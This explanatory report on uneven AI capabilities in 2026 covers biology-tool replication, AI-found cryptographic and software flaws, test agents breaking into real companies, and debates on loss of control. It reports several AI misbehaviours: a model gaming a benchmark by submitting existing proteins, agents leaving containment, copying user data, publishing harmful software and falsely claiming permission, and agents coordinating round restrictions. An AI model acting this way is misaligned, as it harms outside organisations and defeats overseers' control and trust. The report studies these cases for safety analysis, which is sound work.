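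Developers have also started to test longer stretches of laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra carried out a simulated workflow on harmless organisms. A simulation can show whether a model loses track of a long procedure, though it can't test anyone's manual skill. In another test, the model predicted the outcomes of 21 real experiments whose results seven academics had not yet made public. Because the results were private, a high score couldn't come from the model having already read the answers, a common reason for misleadingly high scores.

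### Programming a missing biology tool

A model may also make up for a gap in biology with its skill in programming. Biologists use specialised AI tools to design proteins and other molecules, and some developers keep their tools private to sell them or to prevent misuse. In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio tested whether general-purpose coding agents could rebuild such tools from published descriptions. They gave four models 12 hours, one graphics processor, suitable training data and either a tool's scientific paper or just its abstract, but no internet access.

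The researchers picked three tools of increasing complexity and scored each copy on one main measure, as a percentage of the original's score. An attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool.

| Tool to rebuild | Best result with the full paper | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| A private tool that designs molecules | 101% | All four models came close to the original or matched it |
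| ProteinMPNN, which finds a protein sequence to fit a given shape | 113% | Claude Opus 5 beat the original on this measure |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | 105% | GPT-5.6 Sol looked up known structures instead of generating new ones |

For ProteinMPNN, the original developers' training code reached only 89% in the same 12 hours on the same kind of processor. Claude Opus 5 averaged 101% even when given only the abstract. It may have remembered some of the method, since ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022. Another AI model checked the agents' transcripts and flagged possible recall in 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, but in only three of the 24 attempts at the private tool, which the agents rebuilt just as well.

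GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to succeed on the RFdiffusion3 task only because it submitted a table of existing proteins, so someone who saw only its score would have badly overestimated the model. The best honest attempt, by Claude Opus 5, reached 60%, but nearly all of its structures lacked a feature that most natural proteins have. The time limit may have made the task impossible, since the developers' own code scored zero after 12 hours.

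Each copy reproduces one function of the original tool. A score for designing valid molecules doesn't show that any of those molecules would do something useful in a living cell. The agents also optimised for the measure in a way the original developers had no reason to. Muthupandiyan and colleagues supplied the training data, which a developer could withhold.

The results still weaken a common reason for reassurance, a model's poor performance when asked to do a task directly. A chatbot that is bad at designing proteins may be able to build a program that can design them. A test of the model's own knowledge would miss this ability, and so would a test that gave it no processor or no time to train anything. The choice of harness can matter just as much. In a shorter version of the ProteinMPNN task, with the full paper provided, Kimi K3 scored 71.9% in one harness and zero in another, probably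 because its attempts to use tools failed.

A model's strong programming ability can fill gaps in a person's computer skills, but it does not help the 17 people who had a sound plan and couldn't carry it out in the laboratory. Automated laboratory equipment could narrow gaps in practical skills too, and Hong and colleagues caution that their results do not cover models connected to such equipment.

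### What a repeat trial would settle

If Active Site repeated its trial with the models of late 2026, it could most directly test whether better advice leads to more finished work. Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find greater uplift. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 results were more doubtful. Their median forecast was that 7% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. The same forecasters had expected 27% in the first trial, so they may have overcorrected.

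A repeat trial of the same size might not settle who was right. Suppose better advice raised the number who finished the DNA task from 12 to 25, and a third of those also completed the other two core tasks, as in 2025. About eight of the 77 people with AI would then complete all three. That is twice as many as before, but if five people in the internet group succeeded again, 13 would be needed for a statistically significant difference. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%.

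Researchers could learn more at lower cost by giving people longer than eight weeks or by concentrating on single tasks, where successes are common enough to compare. They could also add a third group that receives a correct written plan from an expert. If people with AI did as well as this group, their remaining failures would be due mostly to practical skill. If they did much worse, the model's advice would still be contributing to the failures. The 2025 trial had no such group, so Rodriguez and colleagues had to infer the cause of the failures from notebooks.

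Even a large, well-designed repeat would test only beginners working alone on tasks that someone else had set up. The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Active Site provided the laboratory and materials and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in others, because a determined person could take longer than eight weeks, ask other people for help, or recruit someone who already had the practical skills. The result of a repeat would be relevant to the lower of Anthropic's two capability thresholds, which concerns people with basic technical training. It would provide little evidence about trained virologists, who can spot bad advice and already have the practical skills to use good advice.

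## Computer security: a single strong skill and poor judgement

In biology, a person has to act on a model's advice before it can do harm. A model that attacks software can test its own work and try again with little effort, so a single strong skill can help an attacker much more than it would in a laboratory. It can also lead a model into systems nobody meant it to enter, as several AI companies discovered in the summer of 2026.

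### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or program comes from its supposed sender. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team designed it to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) then reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

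HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would allow an attack, but they hadn't settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Mythos Preview found one, which reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Restoring the original security would mean doubling the key size, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in September. Nobody had yet deployed it, and its larger keys remain impractical to attack.

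The Anthropic researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. They mostly helped with project management, such as advising on how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking results. The key idea came from two copies of the model working together. One rejected it too early, and the other found a way to make it work.

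"Two years of expert review" may overstate how much scrutiny a scheme received, since reviewers don't work on one scheme full-time. People have also found fatal flaws late in NIST's competitions before. SIKE, an earlier candidate, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. But finding such a flaw with $100,000 and a non-specialist takes far fewer resources than finding it with a team of leading cryptographers.

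A second project nearly ended in failure. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles data in ten or more rounds, and cryptographers study shortened versions to learn how strong the full one is. When an Anthropic researcher asked Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks, it replied that there was nothing easy to find and that the target would have to change. The researcher offered no cryptographic ideas but kept telling it to look for something worth publishing. Mythos Preview then made the best attack of its type on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. An assessor who had stopped after the first runs would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't improve on the attacks.

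Nobody can check the AES attack by running it, because it still requires far too much computation. The model produced the idea within a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish, which made it much easier to verify. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, also describes the two results as very different in quality.

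### A by-product of learning to program

Mythos Preview was already known for its security skills. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its April announcement of the model, that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, which has a reputation for being unusually secure, for 27 years.

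Anthropic attributes these skills to the model's strength in programming and reasoning. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* states that the company did not train it on security tasks, and FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* quotes Anthropic's testers, who wrote that the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Outsiders can't inspect the training data, and data with a great deal of text about programming surely includes some about security too. But the explanation fits Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became much better at hacking even though its developer had removed the security exercises.

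*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, anticipated this. Its fictional model becomes a good hacker through the same training that teaches it to program and browse the web. FutureSearch, whose forecasters worked on the scenario's timeline estimates, admits that the story seemed far-fetched to them at the time. A more recent warning came two months before Mythos Preview, with Claude Opus 4.6, for which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes a marked jump in security skills.

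The size of the improvement was harder to foresee. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt, so these tasks can no longer measure how far it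 is ahead of the trends.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz thinks the model's above-trend score on an index of general capabilities should have surprised nobody, because the model was larger than its predecessors. That is reasonable, but a forecaster would have needed to know that Anthropic was about to release a larger model. An overall score is also only a loose guide to any one dangerous skill.

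According to *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into a working attack 1% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 72% of the time. A much smaller improvement in skill could explain this increase. If an attack took ten independent steps that all had to work, the success rate per step would only have to rise from 63% to 97%.

### What attackers still need

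To break into a system, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but Epoch AI is less sure that it was a large advance in finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded about 3.6 times as many serious flaws as their 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic was providing up to $100 million of free use to people looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much effort.

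Curl, a program that transfers data between computers, was a harder test because it is among the most heavily audited programs in the world and other AI tools had already scanned it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

Models were also less reliable at complete attacks than at individual steps. On a benchmark of complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2% of the time, and Mythos 5, which followed in June, succeeded 36.7% of the time. AISI built two simulated company networks, and Mythos Preview took over one in six out of ten attempts and the other in three out of ten. At those rates, a few retries would usually be enough, provided the first failure didn't alert anybody.

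Poor judgement might matter more on a real network than it did in AISI's tests. The simulated networks were small and had no defenders, and the model started with a foothold inside. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's summary of AISI's earlier tests, points out that nobody was monitoring the systems and that setting off an alarm had no consequences. These results come from the first half of 2026, and later models may well do better. AISI is adding active defences to its tests, which should show whether the gap between skill and judgement remains.

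Attackers often don't need to find new flaws. In April 2026 the hacking group ShinyHunters broke into Canvas, a teaching platform, and exposed 8,800 educational organisations to data theft. Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* reports that the group used a flaw that was already public, and used it again eight days later because nobody had fixed it. A model that excels at finding unknown flaws would have added little to that attack. For defenders who are slow to fix known flaws, a model that writes exploits quickly is a bigger problem. The article also reports that the typical time between the disclosure of a flaw and an exploit for it had fallen to 12 hours.

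Forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 4% chance that a state would use AI to seriously disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country by July 2026, and no such attack occurred. The lack of an attack is weak evidence about what the models could do, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

### The same skill in defenders' hands

Those organisations used it to find flaws in their own software, and Epoch AI collected their accounts. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model on a par with elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said models of this kind had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mythos Preview also raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly because it could prove that a flaw was real by exploiting it. This saves defenders a lot of time, because a person otherwise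 has to investigate each report.

The HAWK attack was a success for defenders too, because cryptographers learned of the weakness before anyone relied on the scheme.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had patched only about 1% of the flaws it had found. The model was so good at finding flaws that repair had become the bottleneck, since busy people have to write each fix, test it and persuade users to install it. In the meantime, an attacker with a similar model could exploit any of the unpatched flaws. Early access is therefore valuable to defenders, but only if they can keep up with what the model finds.

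### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. It later found a fourth case. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

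All four of Anthropic's cases began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company had built the exercises. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in the released versions. Anthropic published a long assessment of the four cases in September.

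| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Gained control of a stranger's system and read one person's details | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
| Opus 4.7 | Copied a real company's user data and deleted an account | Real, but included in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | A replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
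| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software and entered a security company's database | A simulation | It ran out of time |

The Mythos 5 case worries Anthropic most. The public site hosting the harmful software took it down within an hour, but 15 outside computers had already installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that install new software to check it, so the damage was limited mostly by luck.

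That run was jagged even by the standards of these models. Mythos 5 decided on its plan within about 70 actions, then needed more than 1,300 to publish the software. Most of the delay came from trying to open ordinary accounts, which takes most people a few minutes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because sign-up checks are designed to keep programs out. This weakness slowed the model down but didn't stop it from publishing the software.

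Anthropic's August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), mentions a separate incident that AISI reported. Testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online, so a faulty connection can't be the whole explanation. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, however, McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, treats the OpenAI and Anthropic cases mainly as failures of containment and argues that basic security measures still decide the outcome. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, but says a model should also behave well when isolation fails.

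### Ability or motive

Morris and colleagues had described a danger of this kind in January, which they call the "Golem Problem" after the clay servant of Jewish legend that follows orders without understanding them. A system with superhuman skill in a narrow field may lack the common sense to use it safely, and may cause an accident while pursuing an overly narrow goal. A capture-the-flag exercise has a very narrow goal, and the models accessed other people's computers while pursuing it.

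Mythos 5 had a good deal of common sense, though, if that means being able to tell a real company from a practice target. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the evidence it had seen during its run, one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1%. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the fresh copies had to answer the question and the original could ignore it. But the original described 72% of the evidence as part of the simulation, so it was mostly answering wrongly rather than not answering.

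Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real 88% of the time, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the plan only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

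In July, Anthropic explained the incidents mostly as operational mistakes involving models that believed they were in a simulation. By September it instead blamed "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm to finish it. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to its staff and records.

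On this reading, the models' motives were at fault but not malicious. Their only goal, in the loose sense in which a model can have one, was to complete the exercise, and they pursued it too hard. Some would have stopped if they could. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but the command to do so was broken. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and offered it a way to give up without penalty, it always gave up soon after its original target had disappeared.

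Other evidence points towards a limit of ability. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to leave outside systems alone, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in its input, but only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. A person who forgot an instruction that quickly would seem more careless or overloaded than ruthless. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company and usually claimed to have permission. When asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that nobody had. It could reason about authorisation when asked, but had not done so unprompted.

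The history of Mythos 5's training supports Anthropic's explanation. The company trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. Anthropic released the second version because its staff found it more pleasant to use, a decision the company now considers a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these exercises showed much less bias in its reasoning. If more practice at stopping improves the model's judgement, the released version's problem came at least partly from what its training encouraged.

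Newer models also behave better without being worse at hacking. Anthropic built a test that imitated the incidents, with the only solution lying outside the permitted systems, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The test is designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use should be far lower. It also has a flaw that is hard to remove, which is that the two newer models caused harm only after correctly concluding that their surroundings were fake.

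## Whether remaining weaknesses prevent loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. The break-ins of summer 2026 were brief episodes of something similar. Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face's systems operated on their own for days. A lasting loss of control would require far more than a few days of hacking, and some researchers think the gaps in AI systems' abilities make it unlikely for now.

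### How gaps could protect people

To stay out of its operators' reach for months, a system would have to run on computers they couldn't switch off. It would have to pay for those computers or steal access to them, hide its activity, notice when people were close to finding it, and recover from its own mistakes. To do without people entirely, it would also need machines that could repair data centres and power stations. Because all of these steps must succeed, a system with a serious gap in planning, judgement, reliability or physical capability would depend on people for that part, and they could refuse to help.

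Morris and colleagues conclude that a highly jagged system "arguably" poses less risk of loss of control than a smooth one. They reason that such a system may be a specialist that can't carry out a plan across several fields, so people have to step in and will probably watch it more closely as a result. They have no experiment to support this, and they call for research on how jaggedness relates to real risks.

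They see improvement in a system's weakest skills as the warning sign, because it makes complicated plans possible and gives specialised skills better conditions in which to develop. But the weakest skills across all tasks may be the wrong ones to watch. A system that is very bad at visual puzzles might still be able to hide on a server. An assessor would learn more from the weakest of the skills that a particular route to loss of control requires, leaving out any that somebody else could easily supply.

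The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also sceptical of runaway AI, but their argument depends much less on models being weak. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate species. In his conversation with Cotra that year, Narayanan said that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself, and that safety shouldn't depend on this being difficult.

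The break-ins led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise their views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they had underplayed jaggedness and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as computer security, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want more investment in AI control, meaning security measures that limit what agents can do, and are cautiously optimistic that such measures can keep pace with the models.

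They still think one of their main predictions held up. People discovered the agents' behaviour while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. On this view, the gaps gave people an early warning, even though they didn't prevent the incidents. But an agent that was good at hiding would be missing from the evidence, so the clumsiness of the agents people noticed doesn't prove that all of them were clumsy.

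### One decisive skill

Gaps in an AI system's abilities may not protect anyone for long, because the system could use the abilities it has to gain or replace the ones it lacks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he lists six "superpowers" an AI might have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. A system that can improve its own intelligence could use that ability to acquire the other five. The others can also make up for missing abilities, since a system good at hacking could steal computing power and one good at manipulation could recruit people.

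The coding agents that rebuilt biology tools are a modest example of one skill substituting for another. But the researchers told them what to build and supplied the training data. An AI acting alone would first have to work out what it lacked and how to get it, which takes some of the planning and judgement it may be missing.

This is a bigger problem for some of Bostrom's superpowers than for others. Hacking and persuasion bring in resources, but a system with poor judgement may waste those resources or attract attention by using them. Skill at AI research, by contrast, can directly produce a more capable system. Bostrom also had in mind abilities far beyond those of any person, so his argument may not apply to a model that is merely excellent at hacking.

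### From programming to AI research

Programming is one of the models' strongest skills and a large part of AI research. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that found engineering to be a major bottleneck in that research. A model could therefore speed up research even if it had few good ideas of its own. If faster research then produced models with better planning and judgement, skill at programming would have helped to reduce weaknesses in other areas.

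METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this has begun. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

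The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the result is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

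| Forecasting method | Superhuman AI Researcher expected |
|---|---|
| The project's full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated, extended | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI helps them, extended | Mid-2028 |

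The methods agree fairly well, but they all rely on a short stretch of recent data, much of it from one company. The group's forecasting record is also mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, an estimate later revised to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed. Even its most aggressive model at the time gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Either that model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high.

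METR's estimate is fragile. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. 80% of that, calculated in the same way, is a speed-up of only 1.3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even a real 1.7-fold speed-up may not keep growing. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half choosing experiments and waiting for results. If AI only made the coding about six times as fast, their work would go 1.7 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would only double their original speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. The example leaves out computing power, which also drives progress. Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress is a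 much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), both sides still agreed that automating part of AI research would speed it up, "but not dramatically so", because bottlenecks in other parts would hold it back. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

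Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, is less certain about timing. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he notes that OpenAI has predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. He thinks this could easily take anywhere from several months to several years, but he sees a meaningful risk that rapid acceleration leads to an irreversible loss of control very soon.

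METR's main estimate covers well-specified tasks, but the weaknesses that might prevent loss of control are mostly in judgement and in messy, long-running work. So there is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but much less evidence that the speedup is fixing the weaknesses in judgement.

### An OpenAI researcher's change of mind

Someone can accept that these bottlenecks exist and still think they offer little protection. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* is by an OpenAI researcher who was an early developer of Lean, the language used for the Riemann proof, and later helped pioneer training language models to reason in steps. The researcher had expected people to stop finding language models mysterious and come to see them as ordinary, limited tools, as happened with earlier AI methods.

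The researcher still considers the models far worse than people in important ways. The models need an extraordinary amount of data to become competent, and after training they learn only superficially. But the statement says these limitations no longer "meaningfully limit the amount of risk" from further progress. A model that learns inefficiently can still become very powerful if its developer keeps supplying data and computing power.

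In the statement, the researcher also acknowledges what AI can't yet do for research. Models have made coding much faster, but the researcher sees no clear trend in designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments, in deciding what to scale up, or in the time that large experiments take. However, models can try a huge variety of ideas at small scale and apply very advanced mathematics to training. The researcher also considers AI research a fairly simple game because it mostly consists of improving a few chosen measures.

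This is one insider's judgement and contains no new measurements, but its argument about data is convincing. Needing more practice than a person does makes a model expensive to train, but doesn't limit what it can eventually do. The argument is weaker for skills that are hard to practise or score, and keeping control of a situation for months against human opposition may be one of them.

### Borrowed skills

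An AI that can't do something may be able to get someone else to do it. When a person misuses an AI, the helper shares that person's aim. An AI acting against its operators would have to deceive, pay or persuade its helpers, or find people who agreed with it. For example, a freelancer could set up a server for an anonymous client without knowing that the client is an AI.

The system would also have to recognise its own gaps. People were bad at this in the photograph experiment, and language models tend to be overconfident, so an AI might keep attempting tasks it should hand over.

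Other AI models may be less useful than people for making up for a system's weaknesses. Copies of one model have the same gaps, and the Google and OpenAI systems that Prunty and colleagues profiled had much the same strengths and weaknesses. More copies can still help with work that needs many attempts or constant attention. Kapoor and Narayanan describe hundreds of OpenAI agents taking part in the Hugging Face break-in, and other agents using an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. Cotra worries that powerful misaligned systems might coordinate in this way to undermine human control. If they did, people couldn't rely on some AIs to keep the others in check.

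An AI's dependence on people also protects them only if they are willing and able to say no to it. Cotra describes a future in which companies must follow an AI's strategic advice to stay competitive, leaving human chief executives in charge in name only. Narayanan expects something similar but isn't sure it is a safety risk, because he thinks it will happen gradually over decades. The OpenAI researcher believes that people are already losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of research done by models.

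### Gaps that close unnoticed

A capability gap gives people time to prepare only if they notice it closing. Gemini's gap in visual puzzles closed within one model generation. If human scores follow a bell curve, the older model did better than about 15% of people and the newer one better than about 68%. This was only one set of puzzles, but an assessor relying on the gap would have had little time to notice that it had closed.

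Cotra thinks several gaps could close at once. In her view, much of the models' unreliability comes from one or two weak abilities, such as noticing and correcting their own mistakes. To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose an AI makes a mistake on 5% of the steps in a 100-step plan, and any mistake it doesn't correct ruins the plan.

| Share of its mistakes the AI corrects | Chance of completing the plan |
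|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 95% |

The AI makes mistakes at the same rate in every row, so an assessor who measured only that rate would see no change while the plan's success went from almost impossible to almost certain. In practice, the improvement would probably be smaller, because some mistakes can't be undone and others make later ones more likely. Still, it would make sense to test error correction separately.

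Tests can also miss problems that appear only over long periods. OpenAI describes an internal model that was designed to work on its own for very long periods and that disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When staff began using it under monitoring, it behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behavior, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. The case shows that limited, monitored use can reveal problems that existing evaluations miss.

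### What would change each side's mind

Narayanan has described specific evidence that would change his mind. In 2025 he said he would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to do the shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He would also change his views substantially if there were evidence that AI companies were letting their systems make decisions across broad areas, including spending large sums. He and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed if, within a decade, somebody develops and deploys AI that matches top people at virtually everything.

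Narayanan also said that if attackers were gaining an advantage over defenders in computer security, he would be persuaded that developers should consider slowing down at certain levels of ability. He saw no evidence of this in any field in April 2025. By September 2026, he and Kapoor thought it plausible that better agents would upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and they thought there was enough evidence to justify urgent action.

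Morris and colleagues' argument would be seriously weakened if a system with a severe, well-documented capability gap kept itself running against its operators' wishes by getting outsiders to compensate for that gap. It would gain support if highly jagged agents had opportunities to do this over several years and never succeeded.

Cotra's concern depends on how well skills learned in training carry over to earning money, surviving outside the laboratory and avoiding shutdown. If models kept needing a lot of real-world practice for each of these, she would have less reason to expect a sudden change. She says she would welcome this, because harms would first appear in smaller forms. The AI Futures Project gave dates for its forecasts, so they can be checked at the end of 2027. A new METR study would weaken them sooner if it put the AI-driven speed-up at 1.2.

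The OpenAI researcher's mind would be harder to change. The researcher accepts that progress may slow, and a clear plateau would count against the forecast. But the researcher also says that models increasingly detect when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test is little reassurance. That may be true, but it means hardly any behavioural test result could persuade the researcher that a powerful model was safe.

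### The older case for AI risk

Bostrom and others who made the case for AI risk before language models assumed a broadly competent system that would plan far ahead, understand people well enough to deceive them, and behave well until it was strong enough that it no longer had to. Language models write fluently and can be brilliant, but they are unreliable and sometimes careless. People disagree about whether this weakens or strengthens the older case.

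It looks weaker if the main danger was a lack of warning. Models began to misbehave before they were good at hiding it, so companies, researchers and the public saw the problem while the damage was small. Kapoor and Narayanan point to the fierce public reaction to the incidents as evidence that society can respond. If abilities continue to arrive separately, people may have many more chances to learn from small failures, and they can build defences against each danger as it appears.

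The case for "stronger" starts from the claim that training can give a system aims nobody intended, which sceptics could once dismiss as speculation. The OpenAI researcher argues that the rogue agents have now demonstrated this. Some sacrificed themselves for the group, although training had nominally rewarded each agent for its own results. The incidents also showed that a system can start ignoring the limits people set before it is broadly competent. And a fluent model can argue persuasively that people should trust it, which may lead them to give it more power than its judgement warrants.

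These answers concern different parts of the older case. The incidents make it less likely that the first sign of trouble will be a catastrophe, but they are also evidence that training produces behaviour nobody wanted. Whether the early warnings are enough depends on how people use the time they provide. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control measures would be enough without alignment, which is training that makes a system behave as people intend. In the joint essay with Kapoor and Narayanan, members of the project agree that control measures help with weaker systems, but they expect these measures to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If they are right, controls that work well on today's uneven models could give people false confidence about later ones.
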